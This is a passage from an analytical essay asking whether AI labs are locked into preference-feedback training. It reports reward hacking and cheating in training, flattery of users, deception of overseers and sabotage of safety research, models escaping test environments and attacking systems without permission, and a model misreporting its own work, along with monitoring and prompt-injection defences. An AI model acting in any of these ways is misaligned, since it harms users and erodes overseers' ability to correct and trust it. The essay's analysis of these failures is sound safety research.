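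Surge AI, another supplier, sells expert-built tasks that come with a way to grade the result. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training NVIDIA's model on five of Surge's datasets, one at a time, without a supervised stage or a drift penalty. Training on the software engineering tasks raised the model's score on a programming test from 86.9% to 92.1%. Labs can therefore buy material for the newer methods from the same kind of company that used to supply their rankings, which makes contracts a weaker reason to stay with preference-feedback training.

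### What closed labs still use

Nearly all of this record comes from organizations that release their models for download. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their recipes stage by stage, so it is harder to say how much preference feedback they use. Lambert and Timbers say closed labs' 2024 recipes had many stages of RLHF. In his account of how Anthropic stopped its models from blackmailing people, Jan Leike mentions new data for reward models, which suggests the company was still training with reward models in the second half of 2025.

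A sentence in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a closed model, would not be enough to show how much a lab relied on RLHF in 2026. A lab that used RLHF for a brief final adjustment and one that relied on it throughout could both truthfully say that they used it. Readers would need to know the share of training that depends on preference comparisons, which closed labs have little reason to publish.

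### Whether the method really changed

The table of recipes suggests that early investment did little to slow labs down. Contractors' demonstrations, the single-number reward model and PPO have all lost their central place since 2022, and some of the labs that replaced them had spent years on them. In Arthur's terms, no method gained a lead that later adopters could not overcome.

The 2022 and 2026 recipes also share a basic structure in which a model produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Distillation adds a step in which a student model copies teacher models, but most of those teachers learned from scored outputs. None of the recipes in the survey relies on debate or on reading a model's internals. In 2026, Shan and Shao still described RLHF as the dominant way to align language models, although they recommended replacing its reward.

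When judges can't tell good work from bad, training on known answers and test suites is a real change, because these don't rely on the judge's opinion. They still have gaps. NVIDIA, for example, had to delete later versions of the code from its practice environments so that agents couldn't copy the official solution. A rubric helps much less, because an AI grader still has to decide whether each criterion is met and may be fooled in the same cases as the people it replaced. So labs have moved furthest from preference feedback in mathematics and code, where people could already check the answers. For advice, long arguments and other work that is hard to check, where preference feedback should fail first, labs have mostly changed who does the judging.

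This pattern also fits the selection argument better than the lock-in argument. OpenAI started early, and the delays at NVIDIA and the Allen Institute were similar, so there is no sign that the heaviest investors in RLHF moved last.

### Gains in ability and gains in safety

Labs made most of these changes to raise scores on programming, mathematics and work with tools. The gain was large and visible within weeks, and a rival's published result had often reduced doubt about whether the change would work. In the break-even rule, G was high and q was well above the threshold. A safer training method might have none of these advantages. Its benefit could be preventing a failure, and it might lower the scores that customers compare. The record since 2022 therefore shows that labs can rebuild their training within a year when this improves their products, but it provides little evidence about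 whether they would do the same for safety alone.

Some safety training now uses the new methods too. NVIDIA trained one of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teacher models to resist instructions hidden in documents. In each task, a user made a harmless request, such as summarizing a support ticket, but the ticket contained an order to use a sensitive tool. NVIDIA had another model rewrite the order until a smaller model obeyed it, and kept only the attacks that worked. A program then checked whether the teacher used the tool as the attacker wanted. Another teacher learned to decline questions when it was unsure, and the student's score on a test of avoiding made-up scientific answers rose from 46.3 to 78.7 over the two rounds of distillation.

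Both problems suited reinforcement learning because developers could define success exactly. Nobody has written an equally exact test of whether a model gives honest advice on a question its developers can't answer.

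## What labs changed when feedback training went wrong

How labs respond to training failures tells us more about how they treat safety than their changes to the training recipe since 2022, which they made mostly to raise scores. When a model behaves badly after training, the lab has to decide whether to repair the method or replace it. Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of what they did in such cases.

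Most of these were not failures of preference feedback. A lab that keeps training on test suites after models have cheated on them may be making a mistake, but it isn't sticking with preference feedback. Only failures of the judges are directly relevant to the lock-in claim.

### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

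OpenAI trains each update on good example answers and then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

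An invented example shows how adding user feedback and adding memory can each be harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback gets 35% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. Now suppose memory lets the model tailor its flattery to each user, which raises the flattering answer's feedback score to 1. Its total rises to 0.675, and it wins. With memory but no feedback signal, the honest answer would still win by 0.8 to 0.5, so a team that tested the two changes separately would approve both.

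The buttons record whether a user liked a single answer, so they aren't strictly preference comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers. But both have the weakness of rewarding whatever people happen to like. OpenAI has not said what its primary signal is. If it comes from a reward model trained on comparisons, as InstructGPT's did, the older kind of human feedback was limiting the effect of the newer kind.

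User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company gave it to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. It launched the update based on the users' reactions and later called that "the wrong call".

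OpenAI responded quickly. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The lasting changes were mostly to testing. OpenAI said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, let some users try updates early, and allow problems such as deception or a bad personality to block a launch even when users reacted well. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to refine the training and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, so user feedback remained part of the reward.

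Judgments of what people like failed here on something OpenAI cared about, so the episode roughly meets the first condition for lock-in. It doesn't meet the second, because the better option available was the previous version of the same model, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback. It doesn't meet the third either, since the company reacted within days.

OpenAI was slower to measure the problem. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but it had not made any of this part of its release process. A lab can keep using a failing method simply because it doesn't measure the failure.

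### When cheating on tasks leads to wider misbehaviour

Cheating on coding tasks was already a familiar nuisance in November 2025, when researchers at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They trained a model on real tasks from the company's own training that were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the tasks did not reward, such as deceiving its overseers and trying to sabotage safety research.

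The researchers then gave the model RLHF safety training on ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out longer tasks with tools. Three remedies worked:

- preventing the cheating in the first place
- using more varied situations in the RLHF safety training
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there.

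One remedy is to give a model permission to cheat during training. The idea is that cheating may teach a model to be dishonest in general if it goes against the model's instructions, but not if the instructions allow it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related experiment, in which a model trained on demonstrations of cheating did not learn to cheat when the training prompts asked for it.

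The original failure came from automated rewards, so it has no direct bearing on lock-in to preference feedback. The failed repair has some bearing because it used preference feedback. RLHF on chat prompts did not carry over to agent work, which is more demanding. But more varied RLHF did carry over, at least in the experiment, so a lab in that position had an easy fix and little reason to look for another method.

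Anthropic tested the spread of cheating again in 2026 with a larger set of tasks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained a large model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with built-in scoring, that its monitoring or reviewers had found open to cheating. Anthropic then placed the model in simulated versions of recent security incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations, and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

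The comparison with the model's earlier version makes it hard to blame anything but the training. It doesn't show how much harm training would do with a realistic share of faulty environments, because Anthropic chose all 80 for their faults. Another language model also simulated every response from the outside world, and a model may act differently with real systems. Anthropic says that cheating is not the only cause of misalignment.

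Anthropic learned of the danger in early 2025, when it noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat. It built monitors and improved them with each generation of models. In February 2026, the monitors helped catch a problem with Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

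By the spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software and the review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or ways to cheat, and restored them only after they were fixed. The repair was imperfect because human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

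Anthropic's honesty reward from February doesn't fit neatly under automated rewards. The model kept gaming it by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Honesty can't be checked with a test suite, so something presumably had to judge each answer, and that judge gave too much credit for caveats. This is close to the failure that RLHF's critics expect from preference feedback on work that is hard to check. Anthropic rolled training back three days and changed the environments, but it kept rewarding judged outputs.

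Anthropic took over a year to get from a known problem to a complete overhaul, though it improved its monitors throughout. Early investment can't explain why a lab would tolerate the faults of rewards from automatic checks, because those rewards only became central to the leading published recipes in 2025. A growing workload and the value of the resulting models are better explanations.

### What stopped and what resumed in 2026

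Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped parts of their reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, after models being tested gained access to real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed separate incidents at the end of that month.

| Period | What the lab stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July–August, OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use internet tools; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | Work resumed piece by piece under tighter isolation and monitoring; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
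| August, Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks | Most reinforcement learning resumed with a new detector; some environments waited for manual review or a better detector |
| September, OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | OpenAI released new models by late November and kept live internet access out of frontier training |

Anthropic blamed its incidents on weak operational security and two faults in the models. The models explained away evidence that the systems they could reach were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that it could not find a single root cause in its training for the first fault, but that adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it.

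OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described the company's pause as time to meet higher standards for security, monitoring and alignment. Most of the concrete changes were to security and monitoring. OpenAI cut risky work off from the internet and began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at or above a set level of capability. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it checks. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity.

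The monitoring begins with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI adopted the technique to monitor its models and did not announce that it would train them with it. Such training is risky because a model may learn to evade the detector it is trained against. Anthropic modified its new detector to avoid this.

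After a serious failure, OpenAI's alignment plans stayed close to its existing method. They included "improving reward models to better detect and discourage unsafe behavior", training models to be more honest about their actions, and using its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. This further investment in reward models could be lock-in, but only if OpenAI had a better option. The July attack also came from an automatically scored test.

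Both companies gave up a good deal to take these measures. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology news site InfoCom, OpenAI said that its own pause hurt it competitively and that it had acted without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. These sacrifices make it hard to argue that labs are simply unable to interrupt their work, though they did so to make the same kind of training safer to run.

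#### The model that OpenAI held back

The closest case to a failure of preference feedback in 2026 involved GPT-6.1 Astra. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would exceed its permissions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

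The warning was apt, as Astra's score of zero on one test did not carry over to the next model. Less than a month after Astra's release, OpenAI scrapped its successor's planned release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

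Labs usually teach honesty and asking permission by judging a model's outputs. The regression may therefore be a failure of preference-feedback training, but OpenAI has not said which reward caused it, and a conflicting automated reward could have had the same effect. For example, rewarding a model for finishing tasks could teach it to skip asking permission, even if its conduct is judged accurately.

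OpenAI responded by holding back the model and planning more reinforcement learning on the same base model. By Thanksgiving it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. The company gave up one product but kept the method. This doesn't meet the test for lock-in, because nobody has pointed to a better way to teach a model to ask permission that OpenAI could have used that autumn, and two months is not a long delay. A second or third regression of the same kind would be much stronger evidence.

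### Newer alignment training and what it keeps

Labs have also tried newer ways to shape how models behave, and some have reported encouraging results. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that training meant to instil beneficial traits had improved results on 44 of 53 evaluations. If the training had no effect and each evaluation were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of at least 44 improvements would be less than one in a million. Evaluations of similar behaviour tend to move together, however, so the true probability is higher, and the count doesn't show how large the improvements were. This kind of training also still requires a person or a model to decide what counts as an honest or caring answer.

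Anthropic trains its models on a constitution, a long document about the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training data, including explanations of the constitution, example conversations and rankings of possible answers. The rankings are preference feedback with an AI as the judge, but a model can learn from the explanations and examples without anyone comparing two outputs. Constitution-based training therefore reduces a lab's dependence on comparisons but does not end it.

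| Approach | What it changes | Does it still train on scored outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Better reward models (OpenAI) | The quality of the judge | Yes |
| Environments that teach good behaviour (Anthropic) | The mix of tasks in reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Prompts that permit cheating (Anthropic) | The instructions a model receives in training | Yes |
| Constitution-based training (Anthropic) | Who writes the standard and the examples | In part, through AI rankings |

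Anthropic has some evidence that its environments for teaching good behaviour work. In a simulated copy of its most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, a rate that would still be alarming in a product. Anthropic suspects that updated training environments explain part of the improvement, but the models differ in other ways too, and it does not know how well these simulations predict real-world behaviour.

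Researchers at different companies are now working together to study why training goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a bad trait more common. People now mostly argue about this in words. With good measurements, a lab could tell whether a flawed judge, a flawed test or the mixture of the two caused a regression like GPT-6.1 Astra's. It would then know whether the first condition for lock-in held, which outsiders can now only guess at.

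### Safety cases as a condition for continuing

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration, and doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

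The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the guidelines. Under them, labs should remove tasks that reward cheating, adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test, and keep a model's step-by-step reasoning away from automated graders so the model doesn't learn to disguise its thoughts. Labs should also track whether models can tell they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. The guidelines also cover secure test environments, tamper-proof records and live monitoring that can pause a run. They apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment.

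The proposal sets a condition for continuing a run but not for abandoning a method. Under the guidelines, a lab whose run fails can improve its tasks and graders, strengthen containment, monitor more closely, and then carry on with the same kind of training. OpenAI has made two commitments about particular models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it advances to each new stage. In an earlier policy document, OpenAI promised to slow or stop "systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard".

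A strict enough condition for continuing could still lead a lab to abandon a method, because blocked models cost money. Suppose a model trained with the old method earns 10 if it passes review and nothing if it is blocked. A new method costs 4 to build, and its models earn 9 each and always pass. Over four models, the new method brings in 32. The old method brings in 40 if reviewers block none, but an average of 32 if they block one in five. A lab that expects reviewers to block more than that would earn more by switching.

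But a lab may be able to pass the review without fixing the training. If extra monitoring and isolation cost 1 per model and always satisfy the reviewers, the old method brings in 36 over the four models, and the lab should keep it. This is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI said in its November account that it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. Such precautions are a reasonable way to prevent accidents, but they also let a lab keep using a method for longer after it has stopped working.

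To make a lab drop a method, a rule would need to define when the method has failed, not just when a training run has. For example, a lab could decide that if two successive models fail the same honesty test after repairs, it will train the next one without the reward meant to teach honesty. GPT-6.1 Astra might have counted as the first failure under such a rule. Studies of escalation recommend exit criteria of this kind, and OpenAI's guidelines already contain some of the parts, including measurements and blocking thresholds.

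Outside observers have mostly judged the pauses by whether they give safety work enough time. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing is about labs taking long enough to meet reasonable safety standards, not about a delay of fixed length. Axios added that nothing guarantees labs will take that long. A lab could use even a long pause either to repair its current method or to try another.

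### Why a limit on pretraining could increase reliance on reinforcement learning

By December the discussion had moved on to shared limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that labs cross each agreed level of capability only after showing they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI favoured measuring capability with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. It wanted the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

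Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures for pretraining loss, another way to express perplexity. Researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but its weakness as a limit is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

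*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the numbers behind his objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, and o3's was 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

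Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed reward environments can teach models to chase scores. If he is right, a safety rule could entrench training on scored outputs regardless of what labs invested in early on.

He also presented evidence that may favour more pretraining. Anthropic's automated audits gave its larger recent models lower scores for misalignment, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 down to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that models also recognise tests more often now, which makes the scores harder to compare. In place of a single limit on loss, he suggested several measures, all of which a lab could satisfy while still training on preference feedback: capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors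 working inside the labs, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to help build the next one.
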